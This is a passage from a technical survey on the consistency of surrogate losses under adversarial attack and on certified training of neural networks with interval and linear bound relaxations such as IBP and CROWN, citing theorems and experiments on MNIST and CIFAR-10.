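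When the surrogate's minimizability gap is zero, minimizing the surrogate within H also minimizes the error within H. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) notes that the gap is zero for ordinary losses that meet a technical condition called minimizability, but is generally positive for worst-case error under attack, even when H contains every function.

An older way to handle a limited model class is to add the approximation error of its best function. For a surrogate loss, the minimizability gap is never larger than this error, and *Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions and Algorithms for Score-Based Multi-Class Abstention* (2023) shows that it can be strictly smaller. For example, if a model class caps scores at 2, the logistic loss can't fall below log(1 + e^(−2)), about 0.13, on any input. The approximation error includes this 0.13 even though it doesn't affect which label the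 model predicts, while the minimizability gap excludes it.

The choice of loss also determines Γ. For smooth losses such as the logistic, *A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses* (2024) proves a square-root rate. Take an input whose label is +1 with probability 51%. Predicting −1 adds 0.02 to the error but may add only about 0.0002 to the logistic loss, so training must minimize the loss very precisely to get such cases right. The hinge loss has a linear rate, but its corner at margin 1 slows gradient methods. After T steps, standard guarantees bound the excess surrogate risk by around 1/√T for the hinge loss and 1/T for a smooth one. Taking the square root turns 1/T into 1/√T, so in the worst case the two advantages cancel.

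Mohri and Zhong combine the advantages in one loss, which falls in a straight line for margins from −1 to 1 and continues as a smooth curve on either side, with matching slopes where the pieces meet. For two labels and a class that can assign any score to any input, they prove a linear bound with Γ(t) = t. The square-root result doesn't apply because it requires a loss that is curved at margin zero. When they shrank the straight section to margins between −τ and τ, the guarantee weakened by a factor of 1/τ. At τ = 0.00001, the loss did no better than the logistic loss in their calculations.

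They also state a linear bound for more than two classes, but the proof assumes that one set of scores can give every pair of classes its ideal margin. For the version built from the logistic loss, the ideal margin between two classes is 1 plus the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. With three classes of unequal probability, the ideal margins from the first to the second and from the second to the third add up to one more than the ideal margin from the first to the third. Margins are differences between scores, so no scores can satisfy all three. The proof is therefore incomplete, although the bound may still be true.

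### More than two classes

With several classes, a classifier usually gives each class a score and predicts the class with the highest. The obvious extension of the hinge loss, due to Crammer and Singer, compares the score of the correct class with the highest score among the others. The loss is zero if the correct class leads by at least 1. Otherwise it is 1 minus the lead, where the lead is negative if another class scores higher. Like the two-class hinge loss, this loss is convex and never below the 0-1 loss.

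It can nevertheless favour a tie over the right answer. Long and Servedio (2013), in *Consistency versus Realizable H-Consistency for Multiclass Classification*, use an input that belongs to class 1 with probability 3/7 and to classes 2 and 3 with probability 2/7 each. The best prediction is class 1, which is wrong 4/7 of the time. If all three scores are equal, the lead is zero whichever class is correct, so the expected loss is 1. Now raise the score of class 1 by an amount t between 0 and 1. The loss falls to 1 − t when class 1 is correct and rises to 1 + t otherwise, so the expected loss is

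(3/7)(1 − t) + (4/7)(1 + t) = 1 + t/7.

Favouring the most likely class has made the loss worse. The same happens with any scores when no class has a probability above one half. Suppose the top-scoring class has probability p and leads the runner-up by d. If that class is correct, the loss is at least 1 − d. If another class is correct, it trails by at least d, so the loss is at least 1 + d. The expected loss is therefore at least 1 + d(1 − 2p), which can fall below 1 only if p exceeds one half. If the probabilities were 60%, 20% and 20%, a lead of 1 for the first class would reduce the expected loss to 0.8, and minimizing the expected loss would give the right prediction.

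When scores tie, the prediction depends on chance or convention, and training may end slightly to one side of the tie. Raising the score of class 3 by 0.01 increases the expected loss from 1 to only about 1.004, but the classifier now predicts class 3 and is wrong 5/7 of the time, an excess error of 1/7, or about 14 percentage points. Raising the score by less brings the excess surrogate risk as close to zero as one likes but leaves the excess error at 1/7. No function like ψ can rule this out, so the loss is not consistent, meaning that bringing its expected value close to the minimum doesn't always bring the error close to its minimum.

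Replacing the hinge with a smoother curve doesn't make this loss consistent. In *On the Consistency of Multiclass Classification Methods*, Tewari and Bartlett (2007) prove that the Crammer-Singer form is inconsistent for every convex two-label loss they consider, including differentiable ones, because it still has a corner wherever scores tie. They compare it with three other ways of extending a two-label loss to several classes.

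| How the loss treats the scores | Consistent with hinge | With squared hinge | With exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares the correct class with its strongest rival (Crammer-Singer) | No | No | No |
| Compares the correct class with each rival and adds the losses (Weston-Watkins) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Penalizes high scores for wrong classes, with all scores adding to zero (Lee, Lin and Wahba) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
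| Uses only the score of the correct class, with all scores adding to zero | No | No | No |

All three two-label losses in the table are calibrated, so calibration with two labels does not guarantee calibration with more. Another option is to alter an inconsistent loss. Liu (2007), in *Fisher Consistency of Multicategory Support Vector Machines*, proposes either bounding the scores or capping the hinge loss.

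Consistency, however, assumes that training can choose among all functions, and for a limited model class an inconsistent loss can be the better choice. Long and Servedio generated inputs of 100 numbers each and used a random linear rule to assign each input to one of ten classes, so a linear classifier could get every label right. They trained linear classifiers on 10,000 examples, tested them on another 10,000, and repeated this with five different rules. The inconsistent Crammer-Singer loss averaged 94.4% accuracy. A consistent loss, which fits a separate logistic model to each class, averaged 87.5%, and with one of the rules it reached only 82.6%, against 94.2% for Crammer-Singer.

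The random rules made some classes similar, so an accurate linear classifier had to give high scores to some wrong classes too. The Crammer-Singer loss allows this as long as the correct class scores at least 1 higher than every other class. The logistic version keeps pushing down the score of every wrong class, which a linear classifier can do only by distorting the scores of similar classes.

Long and Servedio prove that the difference doesn't come from limited data. Their test case has eight classes with one input each, and the inputs are equally spaced on a circle. Four of the inputs have a probability of 20% each, and the other four have 5% each. A linear classifier can label all eight correctly, but the one that minimizes the logistic loss gets all four rare inputs wrong, for an error rate of 20%.

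The Crammer-Singer loss avoids this whenever the model class contains a perfect classifier and allows its scores to be multiplied by any constant. With a large enough constant, the correct label's score leads by at least 1 on nearly every input, which brings the expected loss close to zero. Any minimizer must then also have an expected loss close to zero, and its error rate can't exceed its expected loss. Long and Servedio call this property realizable H-consistency. It doesn't conflict with the three-class counterexample, because a perfect classifier can exist only if a given input always has the same label, which puts that label's probability above one half.

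Changing the model class can also restore the guarantee. *Bayes Consistency vs. H-Consistency* finds that training a separate hinge or logistic model for each class recovers a perfect classifier too, if training minimizes the loss over a more carefully chosen set of scoring functions.

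## Surrogate losses for worst-case error, and why convex ones fail

Minimizing the usual convex losses over all functions also minimizes ordinary error. This guarantee fails when an attacker can alter each input before classification. A classifier can then bring the hinge or logistic loss arbitrarily close to its minimum and still always be wrong under attack, even though a constant answer would be wrong only half the time.

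### An input with two equally likely labels

If a linear classifier's weights form a vector of length 1, an attacker who can move the input by a distance γ can shift the score by γ in either direction. The attack therefore succeeds whenever the margin is γ or less.

Suppose both labels have probability 1/2 at some input. If the score is between −γ and γ, the attack succeeds whichever label is correct, so the worst-case error is 100%. If the score is above γ, the classifier withstands the attack when the label is +1 and errs when it is −1, so the worst-case error is 50%. A score below −γ also gives 50%, with the labels reversed. The classifier should therefore give a score above γ or below −γ, and both choices are equally good.

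A score of 0, which picks neither class, minimises the expected value of a convex loss φ. The expected loss at a score of α is φ(α)/2 + φ(−α)/2. By Jensen's inequality, this is never below φ(0), the loss at the midpoint of α and −α. The table gives expected losses for γ = 0.5, with 1/(1 + e^α) as the sigmoid loss and 1/(1 + e^(α−1)) as the shifted version.

| Score | Worst-case error | Hinge | Logistic | Sigmoid | Shifted sigmoid |
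|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 50% | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 50% | 1.50 | 1.13 | 0.50 | 0.61 |

The logistic loss is lowest at a score of 0, where every attack succeeds. The hinge loss is equal for all scores from −1 to 1, so minimizing it does not push scores out of the range in which attacks succeed. The plain sigmoid has the same expected value at every score. Only the shifted sigmoid gives large scores a lower loss than small ones.

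Developers usually compute the loss on the attacked input. For a linear classifier this replaces φ(α) with φ(α − γ), which is still convex, so a score of 0 still has the lowest expected loss.

### Which losses and models the theorems cover

*Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification* (Bao, Scott and Sugiyama, 2020) proves that no convex loss of the margin is calibrated for worst-case error on linear classifiers with weights of length 1 and inputs within distance 1 of the origin. Among bounded, continuous, non-increasing losses that meet a further condition on shape, the calibrated ones are exactly those for which φ(α) + φ(−α) is larger at α = γ than at any α between γ and 1. The sigmoid meets this test with any positive shift.

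Awasthi, Frank and colleagues (2021), in *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses*, extended the negative result to generalized linear models, which pass a linear score through a non-decreasing continuous function and add a constant from a wide enough range. For neural networks with one hidden layer, they proved that the worst-case version of any convex, non-increasing loss also fails. The proof requires only that the model class contain the function that is zero everywhere and, for each input, one function that is positive on every permitted alteration of that input and one that is negative on all of them.

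*Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* (Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2022) objects to a convention in both papers, which count a score of exactly 0 as wrong for either label. Under that convention, convex losses fail even without an attacker, because a score of 0 is optimal for them at a tie, when both labels are equally likely. Convex losses still fail when the paper treats 0 as a prediction of +1 instead. A classifier can score an input at 0.001 and its surroundings at −0.001. Its worst-case loss is then almost φ(0), the lowest possible at a tie, but the attacker can reach a score of the wrong sign for either label.

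Their theorem allows the classifier to be any function. A continuous loss φ of the margin can be calibrated for worst-case error only if it is calibrated for ordinary error and 0 does not minimize φ(α)/2 + φ(−α)/2. These two conditions are also sufficient if the loss never increases and strictly decreases near 0. What they call shifted odd losses, such as the shifted sigmoid, meet these conditions. Each is a decreasing function with ψ(−α) = −ψ(α), plus a constant that keeps it from going negative, shifted to the right. These losses are not convex, so training even a linear classifier may get stuck in a poor local minimum.

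### Why calibration no longer gives consistency

Calibration concerns one input at a time. That is enough in ordinary classification, because the best score can be chosen for each input separately. Under attack, the loss at an input depends on the scores of all its permitted alterations, and two inputs may share some of those alterations.

Suppose an input at −0.5 always has the label −1, an input at 0.5 always has the label +1, and the attacker can move either by up to 1. A classifier could achieve zero worst-case error on either input alone by giving the correct label everywhere the attacker can move it. But the attacker can move both inputs to 0, where the classifier gives only one score, so at least one of them must be open to attack.

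The published version of Bao and colleagues' paper stated that calibration implies consistency. Awasthi and colleagues gave a counterexample, and a corrigendum withdrew the statement. Awasthi and colleagues also proved that for linear classifiers with weights of length 1, no continuous loss of the margin, convex or not, is consistent for every distribution. The same is true of the worst-case version of any continuous, non-increasing loss. Their proof flips labels with different probabilities in different regions of a disk, which leaves the most robust linear classifier unchanged but shifts the minimizer of every continuous loss towards a different classifier.

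They also ran simulations with four losses: hinge, logistic, sigmoid and ramp (a capped hinge). In one simulation, the inputs lay on a circle of radius 1 and the attack radius was 0.71. Labels were certain except on one quarter of the circle, where a quarter of them were flipped. The best weights pointed at 45 degrees and had a worst-case error of 50%. Minimizing any of the four losses gave weights at 7 or 8 degrees, far from the best direction, but with an error of about 53%, less than three percentage points above the best.

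The other simulation is more troubling because every label was certain. Positive inputs lay on a vertical line 0.109 to the right of the origin, at heights from 0 to almost 1. Negative inputs lay 0.109 to the left, at heights from 0 down to almost −1. With an attack radius of 0.1, a classifier with horizontal weights makes no errors. Minimizing any of the four losses instead tilted the weights to about 77 degrees from horizontal, and the resulting classifiers erred on 7% to 8% of inputs under attack. Tilting raises the average margin from 0.109 to about 0.51, which lowers the loss, but it brings the inputs near height 0 within the attacker's reach. This happened even with the ramp and sigmoid losses, which were calibrated. The cause is that the weights have a fixed length, so a classifier can't scale up its scores until the loss is near zero. A ramp loss that reaches zero at a small margin,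 still larger than the attack radius, led to no errors.

The negative result for every continuous loss depends on the restriction to linear models. In *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, Frank and Niles-Weed (2023) let training choose among all measurable functions, which in practice means all functions. For a continuous, non-negative, non-increasing loss φ that approaches zero at large margins, they showed that the worst-case version is consistent for every distribution exactly when some α makes φ(α)/2 + φ(−α)/2 smaller than φ(0). Such a loss is consistent because its minimizing scores stay at least a fixed distance from 0, so training can't approach the minimum with tiny scores of both signs. The result confirmed a conjecture by Meunier and colleagues that shifted odd losses are consistent.

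### When convex losses still work

Meunier and colleagues proved that, for the class of all functions, every loss calibrated for ordinary error is also consistent for worst-case error if some function has zero worst-case error. Such a function exists when inputs with different labels always lie more than twice the perturbation radius apart. For a restricted class, Awasthi and colleagues need three conditions: the class contains a classifier with zero worst-case error, it contains one that minimizes the surrogate over all functions, and the loss is calibrated for worst-case error. The example with two vertical lines shows why the second condition is necessary.

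*Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2025) gives a short argument for when zero worst-case error is possible. If an attack succeeds, the attacked margin is zero or negative, so a non-increasing loss φ is at least φ(0). The worst-case error is therefore at most the average worst-case loss divided by φ(0). For the logistic loss, φ(0) is 0.69, so an average loss of 0.05 limits the worst-case error to about 7%. When zero error is possible, the lowest possible loss is also zero, and reducing the loss toward zero reduces the error at the same rate.

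If some error is unavoidable, consistency depends on whether the attacker can create ties. Frank (2024) proved in *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* that for inputs with a continuous distribution, the usual convex losses are consistent exactly when the classifier with the lowest worst-case error is essentially unique. Two classifiers with the lowest worst-case error count as the same if every classifier between them also has the lowest worst-case error.

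Convex losses can be inconsistent even when the labels in the original data are clear, because the attack can make them ambiguous. For example, suppose the two labels are equally common and their inputs follow bell curves centred at −1 and 1, with standard deviation 0.25. Without an attacker, a threshold at 0 errs on only about 0.003% of inputs. For any attack radius below 1, the best classifier is unique and convex losses are consistent. At a radius of 1, the attacker can shift both curves to be centred at 0, which makes both labels equally likely at every input. Always answering +1 and always answering −1 are then equally good, and convex losses are no longer consistent.

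The speed of convergence also depends on the data after the attack. Suppose the likelier label still has a probability of at least 75% everywhere after an optimal attack. By Frank's theorem, the excess worst-case error is then at most 5.2 times the excess hinge loss, or 20 times the excess logistic loss. For convex losses, these factors grow without limit as that minimum falls towards 50%. For the sigmoid shifted by 1, a factor of about 11 holds for every distribution. Frank also proves a slower rate for convex losses whenever the best classifier is essentially unique. It is still an open question which natural distributions keep clear labels under an optimal attack.

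Li and Telgarsky (2023) argue in *On Achieving Optimal Adversarial Test Error* that developers can keep convex losses if they choose the decision threshold after training. Suppose that two inputs each have both labels with equal probability, and that the attacker can turn either input into the other. Scoring the inputs 0.01 and −0.01 gives almost the lowest possible loss, but the worst-case error is 100% with the threshold at 0. Raising the threshold to 0.02 makes the classifier always answer −1, which lowers the worst-case error to 50%, the best possible.

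Li and Telgarsky prove that this repair works for every distribution and for convex, non-increasing losses with a continuous slope. For example, an excess logistic loss of 0.01 limits the excess worst-case error to at most 12 percentage points at the best threshold. That threshold is hard to find because developers would need to know the worst-case error at each candidate. They can only estimate that error, using either an attack, which underestimates it, or a certificate, which overestimates it.

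### Cross-entropy on a worst-case bound

Certified training commonly applies cross-entropy, the log-loss for any number of classes, to proven bounds on a network's scores. Cross-entropy is convex in the scores, so it is not calibrated for worst-case error, but it still gives a sound bound on that error. If the proof cannot rule out a tie between a wrong class and the correct one, the probability assigned to the correct class is at most one half, and the loss is at least 0.69. The share of inputs without a certificate is therefore at most the average loss divided by 0.69, for any network and any distribution. Calibration matters only when training cannot bring the loss close to zero.

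A loose bound can cause that situation even when the real attacker could not. Suppose two inputs, one of each label, have margins of at least 0.5 under any attack, but the bounding method proves only that the margins are at least −0.5. If training multiplies all scores by c, the proven margin becomes −0.5c and the loss on each input becomes log(1 + e^(0.5c)). The loss falls as c shrinks, so training pushes the scores towards zero and certifies neither input, whereas a constant answer would have certified one of them.

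On data with clear labels and a small radius, the failure at probability 1/2 probably matters little. For MNIST digits at a radius of 0.1 per pixel, an attacker could make two images with different labels identical only if they already agreed to within 0.2 on all 784 pixels. Awasthi and colleagues suggest that the lack of a calibrated loss may explain why networks are so much less accurate under attack than on unaltered images. Li and Telgarsky cite a network that reached 95% accuracy on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 with standard training, but only 46% under attack, even after adversarial training. But if photographs of different objects are also far enough apart, convex losses are consistent there too, and the lower accuracy under attack must come from limited data, limited models or imperfect optimization.

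An experiment by Bao and colleagues also suggests this. They trained linear classifiers to tell the digit 0 from each of the other nine digits and measured the error under the worst attack. Averaged over the nine tasks, the error was 10% for the ramp loss, 11% for the hinge, 13% for the sigmoid and 29% for the logistic. At their attack radius of 0.1 and shift of 0.5, only the sigmoid passes the calibration test, yet the ramp and the hinge had lower average errors. Something besides convexity must explain the logistic loss's poor result. The theoretical failure matters more where experts disagree about the labels, or where the radius is large enough for an attacker to turn one class into another.

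## Training neural networks on interval and convex bounds

Exact verification is NP-hard, so certified training uses relaxations to compute bounds at every step. For image classifiers, training on one of the loosest relaxations usually produces better certificates than training on tighter ones.

### Interval bound propagation

Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues turned interval bound propagation (IBP) into a practical training method in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018). IBP computes a lower bound l and an upper bound u for every neuron, one layer at a time. For an input pixel, these are its brightness minus ε and its brightness plus ε.

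The networks alternate between two kinds of layer. An affine layer computes Wx + b, where W holds the weights and b the constants. For this step, IBP describes each interval by its centre μ = (l + u)/2 and its radius r = (u − l)/2. The new centre and radius are

μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W|r,

where |W| is W with every minus sign removed. The new interval runs from μ′ − r′ to μ′ + r′. A ReLU layer replaces negative values with zero. Because ReLU never decreases as its input grows, the new interval is [max(0, l), max(0, u)].

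Each step of IBP gives the narrowest correct interval for each neuron, given the intervals before it. IBP loses precision because intervals don't record how neurons vary together. Suppose the input x lies in [−1, 1], two hidden units both equal x + 1, and the output is the first unit minus the second. The true output is always 0. Each hidden unit has centre 1 and radius 1, so its interval is [0, 2], which ReLU leaves unchanged. The output weights are 1 and −1, so the output has centre 1 − 1 = 0 and radius 1 + 1 = 2. IBP returns [−2, 2], which allows for one unit being 2 while the other is 0.

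*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller et al., 2023) gives a formula for this loss in networks without ReLUs. With two layers, the narrowest correct output interval has radius |W₂W₁|ε, while IBP gives |W₂||W₁|ε. IBP takes absolute values before multiplying the matrices, so positive and negative terms cannot cancel as they do in the example.

IBP can avoid one such loss at the last layer. Suppose the correct class scores h + 1 and another class scores h, with h between 0 and 2. Their separate intervals, [1, 3] and [0, 2], allow the wrong class to score up to 1 higher than the correct one. Subtracting the formulas first shows that it always scores exactly 1 lower. Gowal and colleagues merge the last layer with this subtraction, which gave small but consistent improvements.

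### Linear relaxations

Tighter methods bound each neuron by linear functions of the previous layer instead of constants. They then substitute these functions backwards, layer by layer, until the bounds depend only on the input. In the example above, neither hidden unit is ever negative, so ReLU leaves both as x + 1 and their difference is exactly 0.

These methods lose precision only at unstable units, whose input v can be either negative or positive. Between l and u, the graph of ReLU is flat and then rises, and a straight line from its left end to its right end lies on or above it. This line has the slope λ = u/(u − l). Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, compare several relaxations:

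- DeepZ uses this line as the upper bound and a parallel line through the origin, λv, as the lower bound.
- CROWN, which is mathematically identical to DeepPoly, uses the same upper bound. Its lower bound is 0 if −l is at least u and v otherwise, which keeps the area between the two bounds small.
- hBox uses the interval [0, u] for unstable units but treats everything else exactly.
- CROWN-IBP uses intervals for the hidden layers and CROWN for the output.

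Suppose the two hidden units are ReLU(x) instead of x + 1, so that both are unstable. Their difference is still 0, but IBP and CROWN both bound it by [−1, 1], while DeepZ gives [−0.5, 0.5]. CROWN is usually the tighter method on real networks, but not on every network.

### From bounds to a training loss

Cross-entropy depends only on the correct class's lead over each other class. If the leads are m₁, m₂ and so on, the loss is

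log(1 + e^(−m₁) + e^(−m₂) + …).

*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) shows that replacing each lead in this formula with a proven lower bound gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss, because the loss rises whenever any lead shrinks.

The bound on the loss can be loose even if the bound on each lead is exact. Suppose an attacker can produce only two versions of an image. In the first version, the correct class leads rival A by 1 and rival B by 2, so the loss is 0.41. In the second, it leads A by 3 and trails B by 0.5, so the loss is 0.99. The lowest leads over A and B are 1 and −0.5. The formula combines them even though they come from different versions, and gives 1.10 instead of the true maximum of 0.99.

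Gowal and colleagues found that training on this loss from the start was unstable, so they begin with the ordinary loss and a radius of 0, then slowly increase the radius and the weight of the bound, usually until the two losses have equal weight. IBP requires only about two extra passes through the network. On their small MNIST network, one pass over the training data took 3.5 seconds, compared with 1.5 seconds for ordinary training and 2 minutes for a method based on linear programs.

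The trained networks had unusually small gaps between their IBP bounds and exact results. On MNIST at a radius of 0.3, IBP failed to certify 8.21% of test images, and an exact solver that needs far more computation failed to certify 8.05%. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255, the figures were 55.88% and 49.98%.

Mao, Müller and colleagues show how requiring such small gaps restricts the weights. In a two-layer network without ReLUs, IBP is exact only if all the paths from a given input to a given output have the same sign. If no weight is zero and there are d inputs and d outputs, developers can freely choose only 2d − 1 of the d² signs in the combined matrix. With ten inputs and ten outputs, that is 19 of 100. Such a network can't compute both a + b and a − b with exact interval bounds. In ReLU networks, IBP training made the bounds almost exact but lowered standard accuracy. Training methods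 that didn't use IBP barely tightened the bounds, yet some of the resulting networks were robust, so robustness doesn't require near-exact interval bounds.

### The paradox of certified training

If loose relaxations force such restrictions on the weights, tighter ones should allow better networks. Jovanović and colleagues trained the same small convolutional network on MNIST with each relaxation at a radius of 0.3, and certified each trained network with the relaxation used to train it.

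| Relaxation | Tightness score | Certified accuracy | Continuous | Low sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% | Yes | Yes |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% | No | Yes |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4% | No | No |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% | Yes | No |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | No | No |

The tightness scores all come from one network trained in the ordinary way on MNIST. A relaxation's score is the area under the curve that plots the share of images it certifies against the radius, so a higher score means that the relaxation certifies more. The scores depend on the network, and only comparisons within the same setting are meaningful.

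The tightest relaxation certified 16.6 percentage points fewer images than the loosest. IBP also came first in five of six combinations of dataset and network. In the sixth, a fully connected network trained on pictures of clothing, CROWN-IBP reached 41.1% and IBP reached 40.4%.

The first theorem in the same paper seems to imply the opposite. If one relaxation is strictly tighter than another, the highest certified accuracy that any weights can reach is at least as high under the tighter one. This is because, with the weights that do best under the looser relaxation, the tighter one certifies every image that the looser one does, and possibly more.

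The theorem concerns the best weights that exist, but gradient descent may not find them. hBox is provably tighter than IBP, so it would certify at least 86.8% of images on the network trained with IBP. Yet training with hBox produced a network on which hBox certified only 83.7%, so training missed better weights. The theorem doesn't apply to CROWN and IBP, since neither is tighter on every network.

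### Why tighter bounds are harder to optimize

Jovanović and colleagues attribute the failure to two properties of the loss. One is discontinuity, meaning a tiny change in the weights can make the bound jump. Balauca and colleagues illustrate it with a single-neuron network that outputs ReLU(x + w) + 1, where x lies in [−1, 1] and w is the only weight. For any w between −1 and 1, the lowest possible output is 1, and IBP returns exactly that.

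CROWN's lower bound depends on the sign of w. If w is zero or slightly negative, CROWN bounds ReLU below by 0, so the bound on the output is 1. If w is slightly positive, CROWN uses the line x + w instead. That line falls as low as w − 1, so the bound on the output is w. As w rises past 0, the bound drops from 1 to almost 0, although the true minimum does not change.

Suppose training uses gradient descent to minimize this bound, starting from w = 0.1. The slope there is 1, so gradient descent reduces w. A step of 0.2 takes w to −0.1, where the bound is much higher, at 1. The slope there is zero, so gradient descent cannot move w back.

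For hBox, the jump occurs when a unit becomes stable. Suppose both hidden units in the subtraction example are ReLU(x + w). For w below 1 they are unstable, and hBox bounds their difference by ±(1 + w). At w = 1 they become stable and the bound falls to 0. Because the bound widens as w approaches 1 from below, gradient descent moves w away from the value where the bound becomes exact.

The other property is sensitivity, or how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. Jovanović and colleagues shift the first layer's weights by δ in one direction and write the output bounds as formulas in δ. With IBP, these formulas are piecewise linear. DeepZ and CROWN use the slope u/(u − l), where both u and l depend on δ, and later layers combine many such ratios. For a network with two hidden layers of 100 units each, the resulting polynomials can have degrees up to 60,000. Such functions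 can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

The table is only weak evidence for this explanation. Every method compared with IBP has at least one of the two defects, but the number of defects doesn't predict the ranking. CROWN-IBP has both and does better than DeepZ, which has one. Jovanović and colleagues say they cannot measure exactly how much each property contributes.

A more controlled test in the same paper used IBP with its intervals deliberately widened before every ReLU. When the widening was continuous, certified accuracy fell steadily, to 80.0% with a widening of 1 at each end and 73.4% with a widening of 2. So looser bounds do harm training when the other properties stay the same. A second version widened the intervals by up to the same amounts but in jumps, so its bounds were always tighter than the continuous version's. With few jumps and a maximum widening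 of 1, certified accuracy was 81.8%, compared with 80.0% for the continuous version. With a thousand times as many jumps, it averaged only 57.0%. In these tests, many discontinuities harmed training more than the tighter bounds helped.

Jovanović and colleagues tried redesigning the relaxations, but none of their modifications outperformed IBP. Changing a relaxation to improve one property often made another worse. For instance, they removed CROWN's jumps by always using the sloping lower line, even for units whose inputs are never positive. This made the bound continuous but much looser, and certified accuracy fell.

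### Smoothing the loss

Balauca and colleagues kept the same relaxations but changed the optimization. They used Gaussian loss smoothing, which minimizes the average loss over many randomly perturbed copies of the weights instead of the loss at the weights themselves. In the one-neuron example, small perturbations around w = 0 land about equally often on each side of the jump, so the smoothed bound there is about 0.5. The smoothed bound changes gradually from 1 to near 0 instead of dropping at once.

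The smoothed loss is provably continuous and infinitely differentiable, provided the original loss doesn't grow too fast. Smoothing also makes local minima shallower, but its effect depends on the amount of noise. In one network, noise with a standard deviation of 0.00005 removed a bad local minimum in CROWN's loss, but ten times as much flattened the loss almost completely.

The exact average would take too much computation, so they tested two approximations. Policy gradients with parameter-based exploration (PGPE) compares the loss at pairs of opposite perturbations and moves the weights towards the lower losses, without computing the gradient of the bound. Randomized gradient smoothing (RGS) averages the gradients at a few perturbed points and is up to 40 times faster. The table gives certified accuracy for a small network on MNIST at a radius of 0.1.

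| Relaxation used in training | Ordinary gradients | PGPE | RGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 91.23% | 87.02% | 90.46% |
| CROWN-IBP | 88.76% | 90.23% | 90.71% |
| CROWN (DeepPoly) | 90.04% | 91.53% | 91.88% |

IBP leads CROWN by 1.19 points with ordinary gradients, but CROWN leads by 1.42 points with RGS, and the three relaxations then rank in order of tightness. Apart from the smoothing, RGS training used the same settings as ordinary training. Balauca and colleagues certified every network with the same complete verifier, which can decide any case given enough time, so the new order does not come from certifying each network with a different relaxation.

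The reversal indicates that much of the paradox comes from optimization. CROWN's bounds were equally tight in all three columns, but training used them better once the loss was smoother. PGPE's rough estimates of the best direction lowered IBP's result by more than 4 points, but CROWN's result rose by 1.5, presumably because CROWN's original loss was so difficult for gradient descent.

The evidence for the mechanism is less direct. RGS averages gradients, and in the example with one neuron the gradient is 0 on one side of the jump and 1 on the other, so no average of them reflects the drop. Balauca and colleagues acknowledge that RGS isn't guaranteed to follow the smoothed loss when the original loss is discontinuous, so its success may come more from reduced sensitivity or from the noise.

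Optimization also doesn't fully explain the results at larger radii. On MNIST at 0.3, PGPE raised CROWN's result from 66.69% to 74.28%, slightly above IBP with PGPE, but IBP with ordinary gradients reached 77.23%. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, PGPE slightly lowered CROWN's result, from 22.97% to 22.19%, while ordinary IBP reached 25.72%. Balauca and colleagues suggest that large radii need the stronger restrictions that loose bounds place on the weights. They also say it is unknown whether discontinuity, lack of smoothness and sensitivity are the only causes of the paradox.

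Computation is another obstacle. RGS only doubles the computation needed for training, but CROWN itself took too much to train the seven-layer networks used for the leading results. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, report that IBP-based methods still perform best on image classifiers.

Tight relaxations are more common in training controllers for physical systems. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) uses CROWN at each training step to bound the states the system can reach. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes training on bounds from a verifier built on CROWN. When the bound for a region of states is too loose to prove the required property, training splits the region and bounds each part separately. On a quadrotor task, the resulting model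 was five times faster to verify than one trained by repeatedly finding and correcting counterexamples.

Splitting the input range tightens even IBP's bounds. In the subtraction example, cutting [−1, 1] into ten equal parts narrows the output from [−2, 2] to [−0.2, 0.2]. This is practical when the input has a few variables, but halving the range of each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image would create 2^784 regions.

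### What certifiable networks can compute

Better optimization can't help if no network both computes the desired function and has tight bounds. For IBP, results on whether such networks exist are mixed. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier theorem that, for any continuous function on a bounded region and any chosen error, some ReLU network has interval bounds that match the function's true range to within that error. That network may be very large, and the theorem doesn't show that training can find it.

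The answer changes when no error is allowed. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) gives a dataset of three points on a line that no ReLU network can classify with complete interval certificates, meaning that IBP certifies every interval inside each point's region, right up to where neighbouring regions meet.

Networks with one hidden layer still face a limit when there are gaps between the regions. Suppose the points are 2 apart with alternating labels, and IBP must certify a radius of 0.5 around each. Mirman and colleagues prove that no network with one hidden layer can meet this requirement for nine or more points, although one that is truly robust always exists. A large enough network with more layers can meet it, by the earlier theorem, because the gaps leave room for some error in the bounds.

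Baader and colleagues compare relaxations by asking which piecewise linear functions each one can bound exactly on every input interval when a suitable network computes the function. For functions of one input, IBP can bound every monotone function exactly, but not |x|. CROWN with a fixed choice of lower line can also bound every convex function exactly, including |x|. The comparison does not include DeepZ.

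No relaxation that treats ReLU units one at a time can give exact bounds for a two-input function as simple as max(x, y) on every input region. A network can compute this function as y + ReLU(x − y). When x and y are between 0 and 1, x − y is between −1 and 1, so the best linear upper bound on the ReLU is (x − y + 1)/2. Adding y gives (x + y + 1)/2, which reaches 1.5 when both inputs are 1, although the true maximum is 1. Baader and colleagues prove that every other finite ReLU network for max(x, y) also has inexact bounds on some input region.

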